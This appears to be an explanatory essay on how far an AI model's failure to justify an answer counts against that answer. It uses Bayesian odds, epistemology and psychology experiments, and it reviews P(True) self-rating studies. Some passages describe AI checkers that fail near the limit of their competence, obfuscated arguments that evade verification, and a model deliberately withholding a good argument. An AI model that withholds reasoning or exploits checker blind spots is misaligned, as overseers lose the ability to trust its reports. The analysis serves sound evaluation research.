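# What a model's failure to justify an answer reveals about that answer

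## What counts as a failed justification, and how to weigh it

People ask AI language models questions in physics, medicine, law and mathematics that they cannot easily settle themselves. Since they cannot check the answers directly, many ask the model for its reasons. If the model gives bad reasons or none, most people will trust the answer less. Whether they should depends on how often right answers come with good arguments, and on how well the reader can tell good arguments from bad ones.

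In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave three models 79 physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, and asked for the working in numbered steps. One problem, about a violin with a mute on its bridge, asked in part whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. One model answered "down" and gave a decrease in amplitude as its reason. The amplitude was a different quantity in the problem, so the argument did not support the answer. The answer was still right, because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency.

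A reader who rejected the answer because the argument was bad would have rejected a correct answer. Logicians call this a fallacy, since a bad argument for a conclusion does not make the conclusion false. The bad argument is still a reason for doubt, because a model that confused two quantities may well have got the answer wrong too. The reader needs some way to estimate the probability of that error.

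### What "justify" can mean

Justifying an answer can mean showing that it is true, reporting what caused the model to give it, or persuading a listener to accept it. A justification often succeeds in one of these senses but fails in another.

An argument shows that an answer is true only if it is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. The premises don't need to have been proved first, but models can miss this distinction. *Generative AI Confidently Wrong* (2026) records an exchange in which ChatGPT was asked several times whether a very simple argument of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B" was sound. ChatGPT went from a qualified yes to no and back to yes without receiving any new information. One of its errors was to confuse whether the premises were true with whether anyone had independently demonstrated them.

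The reason a model gives for an answer may not be what caused it, but a sound argument still establishes its conclusion.

Whether a justification persuades people is a separate question from whether it is correct. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines an AI system that proposes a plan for sharing out public services among several districts. Software has checked a formal proof that no permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts still object, because under the plan they would wait far too long for service. They dispute the requirements that the planners started from, not the proof. The opposite case, in which a worthless argument persuades a listener, is more worrying here.

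The inference from a failed justification to a doubtful answer uses "justification" in the first sense, showing that the answer is true. Persuasion also matters, because a checker has to decide whether the argument passes. The checker may be a person, another model, the same model, or software that tests each step of a formal proof. Some papers call it a "verifier" or "monitor". A judge is a checker that considers arguments and then picks an answer. A model fails to justify an answer when it is asked for an argument and gives none, or gives one that the checker rejects.

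### The forms that failure takes

Sometimes the model gives no argument, either because it only restates its answer or because it reaches its output limit. On *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, the model Qwen3.5-9B failed 208 of 794 problems, and on 41 of those it had hit its limit of 65,536 tokens (fragments of words).

More often, the model gives an argument that contains a false step. Yeadon and colleagues look for the first one, meaning the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the model's own earlier reasoning. They don't count it as an error when the model tries an approach and drops it, or when it leaves out the proof of a plausible claim. An argument can therefore contain no false step and still fail to establish its conclusion, so a checker who insists on a complete proof will fail work that they would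 label clean.

An argument may also contradict itself. Graders for *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built on theoretical physics research, forgive an intermediate slip if the model explicitly corrects it, but an unresolved contradiction in a required argument invalidates the answer. They also reject a correct final formula without a derivation when the question asks for one.

Some arguments are too long to check. *Trust but Verify* (2026) adapts the theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover answers a verifier's questions. That theory assumes the verifier can confirm good responses and find errors within a finite "fatigue limit". Past that limit, a sound argument looks much like an obfuscated one (a long argument for a false claim, with an error that nobody taking part can locate), so a cautious checker will reject both.

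### Why a missing argument cannot help an answer

A wrong answer never has a sound argument, because the conclusion of a sound argument must be true. If the checker never makes a mistake, every wrong answer therefore fails. Failure is then at least as common among wrong answers as among right ones, so a failure can lower belief in the answer or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

How much a failed justification should lower our belief in an answer depends on how often the model can justify its right answers. Failure is strong evidence against the answer if the model can nearly always give a sound argument when it is right, but weak evidence if most of its right answers come from memory or from a skill it cannot explain.

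A justification counts only if it argues from premises that the checker can assess separately from the answer. Otherwise every true answer would have a sound argument, because it could serve as its own premise. "The frequency falls, therefore the frequency falls" is valid and its premise is true, but it is no use to anyone who doubts the answer. "Wrong" also has to mean false, and graders use the word more loosely. In *Physics*, 28 of the 173 wrong answers from Qwen3.5-9B that the researchers classified had correct physics but a defective final answer, for instance a verbal description instead of the required formula. Answer keys contain errors too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. An answer that disagrees with such a key can have a sound argument behind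 it.

### From a checker's verdict to a probability

Real checkers do make mistakes. They reject some good arguments and pass some bad ones, and nobody observes the soundness of an argument directly, only the verdict. Two numbers describe how the verdicts fall:

- Completeness, c, is the share of right answers whose argument passes the checker.
- The false-pass rate, s, is the share of wrong answers whose argument passes. Proof theorists call it the soundness error.

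Both depend on the model as well as the checker. A model that writes poor arguments for its right answers lowers c no matter how good the checker is.

A right answer fails with probability 1 − c, and a wrong one with probability 1 − s. Let p be the probability that the answer is right before anyone asks for an argument. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

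P(right | failure) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

The rule is easier to use in terms of odds. Dividing the probability that the answer is wrong by the probability that it is right gives

odds of wrong after failure = odds of wrong before × (1 − s) / (1 − c)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of failure, which is how many times more likely a failure is for a wrong answer than for a right one. Failure counts against the answer only when this ratio is greater than 1, which happens exactly when c is greater than s. If c equals s, failure carries no information, and if c is smaller than s, failure counts in the answer's favour. If the checker is infallible, s = 0 and the ratio is 1 / (1 − c), which is never less than 1.

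Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. The table shows three combinations of c and s.

| c | s | Likelihood ratio of failure | Chance right after a failure | Chance right after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 8 | 23% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.14 | 67% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 77% | 58% |

In a set of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. With c = 0.9 and s = 0.2, 70 right answers and 240 wrong ones fail, so about 23% of the failures are right answers. If c falls to 0.3 while s stays at 0.2, 490 right answers fail along with the same 240 wrong ones, and the share rises to 67%. Failure is now only weak evidence against an answer, because right answers fail almost as often as wrong ones. If s also rises to 0.5, only 150 wrong answers fail, and a failure slightly raises the probability that an answer is right, from 70% to 77%.

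That last result is consistent with the logical point that wrong answers have no sound arguments, because unsound arguments can still pass. The result might occur if a model recalled its right answers and defended them clumsily, but reached its wrong ones through fluent reasoning that the checker accepted. An arguer's truth advantage is how much more often it succeeds when the claim it defends is true than when it is false. In this setting it equals c − s, which is negative in the third case.

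Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the companion rule that when an argument passes, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by c / s. Aksu also shows that when c and s are equal, no number of such checks improves on the model's original reliability. When c is smaller than s, a user who knows this can recover the information by reversing the verdicts. *Trust but Verify* describes a real case in which c and s were nearly equal. AI checkers working close to the limit of their own competence rejected good arguments and missed flawed ones, and on Humanity's Last Exam their verdicts fell to near chance.

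The two rules also show that a pass and a failure can carry different weight. Proof software has a false-pass rate close to zero, so an answer that passes is almost certainly right. But if the model can write a formal proof for only 5% of its right answers, a failure lowers the probability that the answer is right only from 70% to 69%. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) explains that the prior probability is an average of the probabilities after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the first row of the table, 69% of arguments pass and 31% fail, and 0.69 × 91% plus 0.31 × 23% comes to 70%. Anyone who would believe an answer more after a good argument must therefore believe it less after a failure, even if only slightly.

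### How hard anyone looked

A model's completeness rises with the effort that goes into finding an argument, and at zero effort it is zero. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, illustrates this with bear tracks outside a cabin. Someone who looks and sees no tracks has evidence that no bear came by, but someone who never looks learns nothing, because they would see no tracks either way. Likewise, a model that gives a bare answer when nobody asked for reasons has not failed to justify it. A bare answer also reveals little if the user told the model to reply in one word. Stephens gives a parallel case, in which a friend at the cabin always covers up the tracks, so seeing none is no longer evidence that no bear came.

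Repeated failures quickly lower the probability that an answer is right. Suppose each attempt independently produces a passing argument for 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. One failure lowers the prior of 70% to about 64%. Five failures in a row lower it to about 40%, because five attempts would have produced at least one passing argument for 83% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones.

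The attempts are probably not independent, though, because a model with a gap in its knowledge will tend to fail in the same way each time. If it can never produce an argument for half of its right answers, c cannot rise above 0.5, however many attempts it gets. The chance that the answer is right will then not fall below 54%, even with an infallible checker. A long run of failures is strong evidence against an answer only if the model would probably have produced an argument by then had the answer been right.

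### Arguments from ignorance

Since John Locke, philosophers have called reasoning from a lack of proof an "argument from ignorance". The usual example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", and logic textbooks commonly list the pattern as a fallacy. Yet doctors reason similarly when they call a drug safe because nobody has found side effects. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) proposed that such arguments are legitimate but vary in strength, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

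Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, give the formula. Three quantities fix the strength of "no toxic effect appeared, so the drug is not toxic". Sensitivity is the chance that the test shows an effect if the drug is toxic. Selectivity is the chance that it shows none if the drug is harmless. The third quantity is the prior probability that the drug is toxic. Then

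P(not toxic | no effect) = selectivity × (1 − prior) / [selectivity × (1 − prior) + (1 − sensitivity) × prior]

The calculation for a failed justification is the same, with "right" in place of "toxic" and "an argument that passes" in place of "effect". Sensitivity is c and selectivity is 1 − s. The argument for ghosts is weak because nobody has a test that would reliably detect them and because most people think they are improbable to begin with, not because of the argument's form.

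A rival account holds that the argument for ghosts fails because it shifts the burden of proof, which lies with whoever makes a claim. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, reply that this labels the weakness without explaining it. Negative evidence is sometimes a good reason to believe a claim, so one first has to know why it is a bad reason here. The reply also applies to AI models. Perhaps a model should give its user an argument for any claim it makes, but that obligation doesn't affect how probable the claim is.

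The same paper explains why a positive result is usually more persuasive than a negative one. Starting from even odds, a positive result is stronger evidence whenever selectivity exceeds sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1, which is true of many clinical and psychological tests. A strict checker with c = 0.3 and s = 0.01 meets both conditions. From even odds, a pass makes the answer 97% likely to be right, while a failure makes it only 59% likely to be wrong.

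Hahn and her co-authors also explain incomplete searches using epistemic closure, the degree to which a source contains everything relevant. A railway timetable is closed, so if it does not list Hatfield, the train does not stop there. If everybody invited to a staff picnic has replied, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming" is good evidence that Smith will come, but it is worthless if nobody has replied. *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives the example of a missing red sock. Someone who has tried only the drawer and the washing machine can be fairly certain that the sock is lost, and someone who has looked through the whole house can be certain.

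People's intuitions roughly follow this account. In one experiment, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir showed 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues and asked how convinced a character should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The reliability of the source mattered far more, with arguments from reliable sources averaging 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. In a second experiment, with 72 students, the relative strength of positive and negative evidence varied with the setting, which was a library catalogue, a set of hospital notes, a newspaper archive or a timetable. These results support the direction of the effects more than their size, because there was no correct rating to compare them with. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) applied the same approach to circular arguments and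 slippery slopes.

Harris and colleagues came closer to testing size, using a case that resembles a model offering a weak argument. Students read a university application from James, a would-be mathematician, with a reference that praised only his punctuality and smart appearance. When the reference came from his mathematics teacher, readers thought less of James. When it came from a tutor who met him once a term, their opinion did not reliably change. The teacher would have mentioned any mathematical talent, but the tutor might not have known about it. Predictions calculated with Bayes' rule from the readers' own probability estimates correlated with their ratings at 0.43, a moderate fit for a formula with no adjustable parameters. By the same reasoning, a weak argument counts heavily against an answer only if the model would normally have given a strong one. This reasoning also assumes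 that the source would share favourable information, whereas a model might deliberately withhold a good argument. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, show how a silent source's motives alter the inference.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the purely probabilistic view on the grounds that geologists who study the distant past treat missing evidence as significant even where they little expected to find any. On Brewer's account they are entitled to, because doing so gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. That is a good reason to look further into an answer after a failed justification, but it does not seem to be a reason to think the answer less likely. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, raises the harder problem that absence of evidence is typically not objective evidence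 of absence, because objective evidence needs objective likelihoods. The likelihoods here are 1 − c and 1 − s. Someone who has not measured them can still update on a failure, but has to guess by how much.

### Calibration and AUROC

Many experiments replace the pass-or-fail verdict with a score. For example, a researcher may show a model its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability the model gives to the word "True", which is called P(True). Researchers assess the quality of such scores with two measures that are easy to confuse.

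A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. Suppose a model gives ten answers, rates five at 80% and five at 40%, and gets four of the first five and two of the second five right. It is perfectly calibrated on these answers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The ten answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

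If the model had assigned confidences of 99% and 90% instead of 80% and 40%, its AUROC would be the same but its calibration would be very poor. If it had assigned 60% to every answer, it would still be perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten answers are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Users need a good AUROC to tell which answers to doubt, and good calibration as well to know how much to doubt them.

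A pass-or-fail verdict has an AUROC too, equal to (1 + c − s) / 2. For the three cases in the table it is 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40. Yeadon and colleagues report AUROCs for eight AI checkers on the related task of distinguishing flawed physics arguments from clean ones without seeing the correct answer. The scores ranged from 0.47 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 0.90 for Anthropic's Fable 5. DeepSeek's model flagged 97% of the flawed arguments, more than any other checker, but it also flagged 92% of the clean ones, so its objections were almost useless. Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed arguments and 4% of the clean ones, so it was about 19 times as likely to object to a flawed argument as to a clean one.

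## Knowing without being able to say why: philosophy and studies of people

A person can be right about something without knowing why. Philosophers have invented extreme cases to test what knowledge requires, and psychologists have studied milder ones in the laboratory. Both help with the question of how often right answers lack a good argument.

### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980 the American philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence about where the President is.

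Lehrer (1990), in *Theory of Knowledge*, gives a mechanical version. Without Mr Truetemp's knowledge, a surgeon implants a device in his head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. When he thinks it is 104 degrees, he is right. If someone asked him how he knew, he could not say.

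BonJour and Lehrer both conclude that these men's beliefs are not knowledge. BonJour relies on internalism, the view that whatever justifies a belief must lie within the believer's own perspective. One definition quoted in Feldman and Conee's *Internalism Defended* requires the justifying facts to be "cognitively accessible to that person". From Norman's perspective, his belief about the President is no better than a hunch, and BonJour thinks it is irresponsible of him to hold it.

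The main rival is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this theory a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows anything about the process. Goldman added a condition, which *Justification and Reliability* (Doğan 2004) states as the absence of an undermining reliable process. This condition lets Goldman agree that Samantha, another of BonJour's clairvoyants, is not justified. She ignores good evidence that the President is elsewhere, and she would have given up her belief if she had attended to it.

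Norman is a harder case because he has no contrary evidence to ignore. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts this "clairvoyance problem" among the three most important difficulties for the theory. Goldman later answered that Norman ought to reason about his own case. If he were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed strange hunches that turned out to be true. He has noticed none, so he should conclude that he has no such power and distrust the belief. Like the inference from missing bear tracks, this reasoning relies on missing evidence, and it works only if Norman has had enough chances to notice. It also leads him to a false conclusion, since he does have the power.

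The debate remains unsettled. Doğan holds that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for justification. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, thinks BonJour's objections depend on a questionable idea of what a responsible believer must do.

### Being justified and showing it

William Alston thought that much of this dispute came from confusing being justified with justifying a belief. *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (Alston, 1985) describes the first as a state that a person is in and the second as something a person does. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if they have done nothing to show it. If people had to justify a belief in order to know it, most of what they learn through their senses would not count as knowledge.

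A weaker requirement is that people be able to cite their evidence when challenged. Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, thinks that even this asks too much. His dog knows that a walk is coming because it sees him take out the chain, but it cannot cite the chain as evidence. Adults who are used to giving reasons may also be unable to identify what a particular belief is based on. Alston suspects that philosophers like the requirement because they confuse a belief with the further belief that one is justified in holding it. The requirement is more plausible for someone who claims to be justified, but he doubts it even there, because a person can have good grounds for believing that somebody is in the room without being able to say who.

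Alston makes a similar point against the sceptic who asks us to rule out that some spirit is producing all our experiences. Someone who does not know whether their dinner is cardboard may still be eating real food, which will nourish them.

The listener, though, needs a reason to trust what the speaker says. I may see the milk directly, but you are in the next room and have only my word for it, so you need some grounds for thinking that I am in a normal condition and know the language. An argument from me can supply such grounds, and so can my record of being right. Alston is answering another philosopher, Bruce Aune, who had argued that clear-headed people never accept a claim merely because someone makes it, and had concluded that every belief needs support from other beliefs. Alston replies that this is true only of the person hearing the claim.

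### The speaker's entitlement and the truth of the claim

Suppose a man says that the President is in New York but, when asked why he thinks so, cannot give a reason. If he really has none, an internalist will say that he is not entitled to the belief and should drop it. A reliabilist will want to know how he formed the belief, and we cannot learn that from his failure to give a reason. Alston holds that the man may be entitled to the belief even though he cannot show that he is.

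These disagreements are about Norman, not about where the President is. In BonJour's story, Norman's power is completely reliable, so anyone who accepts the story should be certain that the President is in New York, even a reader who thinks Norman is irrational. The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* quotes BonJour as writing that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion". A reader can accept that and still think that a person without a reason is very likely to be right. If a less reliable clairvoyant were right nine times out of ten and never gave an argument, c and s would both be zero, and the clairvoyant's silence would not be evidence either way.

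In practice, listeners do not know whether they have met a Norman. Imagine 1,000 people who say confidently where the President is. Nine hundred have followed the news, are right 95% of the time, and can all cite a report. The other hundred are guessing, are right 10% of the time, and can cite nothing. Before anyone asks for reasons, a speaker has an 86.5% chance of being right. Anyone who then has no reason to give is a guesser, with a 10% chance of being right. Replacing five of the guessers with Normans, who are always right, would raise that chance only to 14.5%.

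The missing reason is strong evidence against the claim here because it shows what kind of source the claim came from, and most sources of that kind are unreliable. It would be much weaker evidence if clairvoyants were common. A listener who had checked fifty of Norman's earlier claims and found them all true could reasonably believe the next one without any argument.

### People who misreport their reasons

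Real people often resemble Truetemp in small ways. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. If you ask someone for their mother's maiden name, they answer at once, but if you ask how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came to them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré was stepping onto an omnibus when he suddenly saw that certain transformations he had been using were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He was right, but he could not have given a proof at that moment because he only worked through the verification later.

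Nisbett and Wilson's main evidence concerns people who explain their own thinking incorrectly. In an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. They said it had just dawned on them. One of them, a professor of psychology, reported images of monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

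Their solution was still correct, and they could prove it by tying the cords together, so Maier's results are little help in estimating how often people can support their right answers with a sound argument. The results do suggest that a confused account of how somebody reached an answer is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

In one of their own experiments, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later asked them to name, for instance, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

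In another study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked, almost all denied that it had mattered. The pairs did not differ in any quality the shoppers cited instead, so a checker who accepted their reasons would have been passing arguments for a false claim, which raises s.

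Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared such invented reasons with real ones. People chose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenter then covertly handed them the one they had rejected. Many did not notice and went on to explain why they had chosen it. When the researchers compared the wording of these explanations with explanations of real choices, they found very few differences. c and s would therefore be nearly equal for a checker who had only the words to go on.

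Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Some people may have been right that another cause mattered more than the one under study. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 philosophy article, argues that the usual reading of the stocking study is wrong about what introspection could be expected to reveal.

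### Moral dumbfounding

In 2000 Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy looked for people who keep a judgement after every argument for it has failed. They interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about stories written so that nobody came to harm. In the most famous one, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of birth control, keep the night a secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer played devil's advocate against the reasons the students gave for condemning them. At the start 20% of the students said the siblings' behaviour was OK, and at the end 32% did. The rest still disapproved, and some said they could not explain it but just knew it was wrong.

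The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt concluded from it that knowing that something is wrong and explaining why are "completely separate processes". The study was never published in a journal, but it strongly influenced moral psychology. According to the doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), the study was for many years the only direct evidence of moral dumbfounding.

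Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had good reasons which the interviewer had talked them out of mentioning. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences.

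They then repeated the interview with 28 students, who could choose from a printed list of reasons and add their own. Of the 21 who disapproved, 19 heard the counterargument, and none of them changed their mind. The average number of reasons fell from about two to 0.28, and 15 of the 21 endorsed the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still believed that the siblings' actions would have bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

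So the interview was a poor test of whether the students had reasons, because the interviewer ruled out the reasons they held and then recorded that they had none. Any checker who does this will lower c.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who truly had no reasons, meaning they believed both that the siblings' behaviour in the story was harmless and that harmless acts are not wrong. Only 14 of 53 students met both conditions. Four of these had said the behaviour was not OK, but one explained that he had only been describing what society thinks, and two resolved the conflict when the interviewer pointed it out. That left one student of the 53, about 2%, who was truly dumbfounded.

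The evidence doesn't show that dumbfounding is as rare as this figure suggests. The criteria excluded 39 of the 53 students. Only three of the remaining 14 really disapproved, and one of them was dumbfounded. Three people are too few to estimate a rate from. Royzman and colleagues also accept that some students may have inferred the harm from their feeling that the act was wrong, in which case their reasons were sincere but did not produce the judgement. Their case against the original interview is much stronger than their case that dumbfounding hardly exists. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) also explains the effect by the reasons people have.

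More basically, we can't use these interviews to compare how often justified and unjustified verdicts are true, because nobody has an answer key for whether Julie and Mark did wrong.

### When reasons are hard to find

People also draw conclusions from their own difficulty in finding support for a claim. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1990), 40 women at a German university each described six or twelve occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. They found six examples fairly easy to produce and twelve hard. They then rated their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more assertive.

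| Examples recalled | Assertive behaviour | Unassertive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Women who had produced twelve examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as less assertive than women who had produced six, despite having twice as much evidence. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that the women took the difficulty of finding twelve examples as a sign that such behaviour was not typical of them. The result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students found the same effect and met that standard.

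It was sensible for the women to take difficulty into account, but they seem to have given it too much weight. Suppose that 95% of assertive people and 60% of unassertive people can easily think of six examples. An unassertive person is then eight times as likely as an assertive one to struggle to find six. If only 10% of assertive people and 5% of unassertive people can easily think of twelve, nearly everyone struggles, and the ratio drops to about 1.06. In pretests, most students could easily think of eight or nine examples but found it very difficult to think of more than ten, so struggling to find twelve should hardly have changed what the women thought of themselves.

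Some of the students did allow for the cause of the difficulty. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a further experiment from the original series, in which participants could attribute their difficulty to distracting music. Those who had recalled twelve examples now rated themselves as more assertive than those who had recalled six. But in the second experiment, simply telling people that others had found the task easy or hard, which was the information they needed, did not significantly change the overall pattern.

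Researchers still disagree about how reliable the effect is. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) points out that people sometimes rely on the number of examples instead of the ease of finding them. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) reviewed many such experiments and found a medium-sized effect on average, but the feeling of ease accounted for only about a third to a half of it. The women's ratings are better evidence that people sometimes treat difficulty as a reason for doubt than that they consistently do so.

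### A weak argument from someone who should have a strong one

People draw the same kind of inference when someone supports a claim poorly. Readers thought less of James when his mathematics teacher praised only his punctuality and smart appearance. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain that the readers were responding to what the teacher left out. Without that explanation, their reaction can look like a violation of Bayes' rule, since they had heard only good things about him.

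A pass-or-fail verdict hides this because it doesn't distinguish a weak argument from no argument. Suppose a well-informed speaker who wants to convince us gives a strong argument for 80% of true claims, a weak one for 15% and none for 5%. For false claims, the speaker finds a strong-looking argument 10% of the time, a weak one 50% of the time and none 40% of the time. If we start from even odds, a weak argument counts against the claim, lowering the chance that it is true to 23% (15/65), but hearing no argument lowers it further, to 11% (5/45).

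Another speaker might know little about the subject and give weak arguments for 50% of true claims and 45% of false ones. A weak argument from this speaker raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 53%. The argument may be word for word the same in both cases.

### When unexplained expert judgement deserves trust

Some experts regularly make good judgements that they cannot explain. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people such as firefighters, whose intuitions often save lives. They examined their apparent disagreement about expert intuition and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that an intuition should be trusted only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had a good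 opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

A valid environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands that they played well, but the best moves reliably improve their chances. In contrast, people learn little from practice at picking individual stocks, because the price probably already reflects whatever the public knows. Larrick and Feiler similarly argue in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only where the task is predictable. Kahneman and Klein do not consider an expert's confidence a reliable guide to accuracy.

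One of their examples is a group of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first, the nurses could not describe how they knew. They had learned to recognise a pattern through experience, without having to put it into words.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions mainly concern p, the prior probability that a judgement is right. Under these conditions, c can be very low even when p is high, because practice can teach someone to recognise an infection without teaching them to argue for the diagnosis. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

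| Judgement | Chance right beforehand | c | s | Chance right after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse senses an infection | 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 89% |
| An accountant gives a total | 90% | 0.95 | 0.2 | 36% |
| A stock picker names a winner | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |

The nurse and the accountant are equally reliable, but an accountant who is right has nearly always done a calculation and can show it. If the accountant can't, something has probably gone wrong. The nurse's failure to explain is almost no evidence about whether the nurse is right. The stock picker's is no evidence either, but for a different reason, which is that a fluent story is as easy to tell about a bad pick as about a good one. That is no reason to trust the pick more, because it was unlikely to be right to begin with.

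A low c need not be permanent. When researchers questioned the nurses about particular cases, they drew out a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. If training in those cues raised c to 0.8, colleagues would have reason to doubt the judgement of a nurse who could point to none of them, because the chance that it was right would fall from 90% to 67%.

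## Experiments in which a model rates its own answer

Users can ask a language model to rate its own answer without justifying it. Accurate ratings would be especially useful for correct answers that the model cannot justify, because it could give a high rating to an answer it recalled from memory even if it had no argument for it.

### How P(True) works

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known way to have a model rate its own answer. The researcher asks a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and the model answers. A second prompt repeats the question, presents the model's answer as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. P(True) is the probability the model gives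 to the "True" option, which the researcher reads before the model picks a token.

Later studies usually calculate P(True) from the probabilities of the two permitted replies alone. If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, P(True) is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

An argument gives the user premises and steps to examine, so the user can reject the answer because of a particular error. P(True) gives only a score, and a score of 0.2 might come from a flaw in the answer, an unfamiliar topic or the wording of the prompt. Someone also has to choose a cut-off to turn the score into a pass or a failure, and raising the cut-off lowers both c and s.

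### The first results, in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The main tasks were trivia, story completion, arithmetic, school mathematics problems and short programs. Larger models almost always rated their answers more accurately. Answers the largest model rated above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers as a whole, and this gap widened with model size. The researchers took this as a sign that models were improving faster at checking answers than at producing them.

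The prompt made a large difference. When the model saw only the question and its answer, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding 20 solved examples improved calibration but improved AUROC much less.

Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped. For a question about who the third president was, the list might contain James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model could compare Monroe with the alternatives. Ratings improved significantly on short answers but less on programs and on mathematics, where the model rated a full written solution and so came closest to checking an argument.

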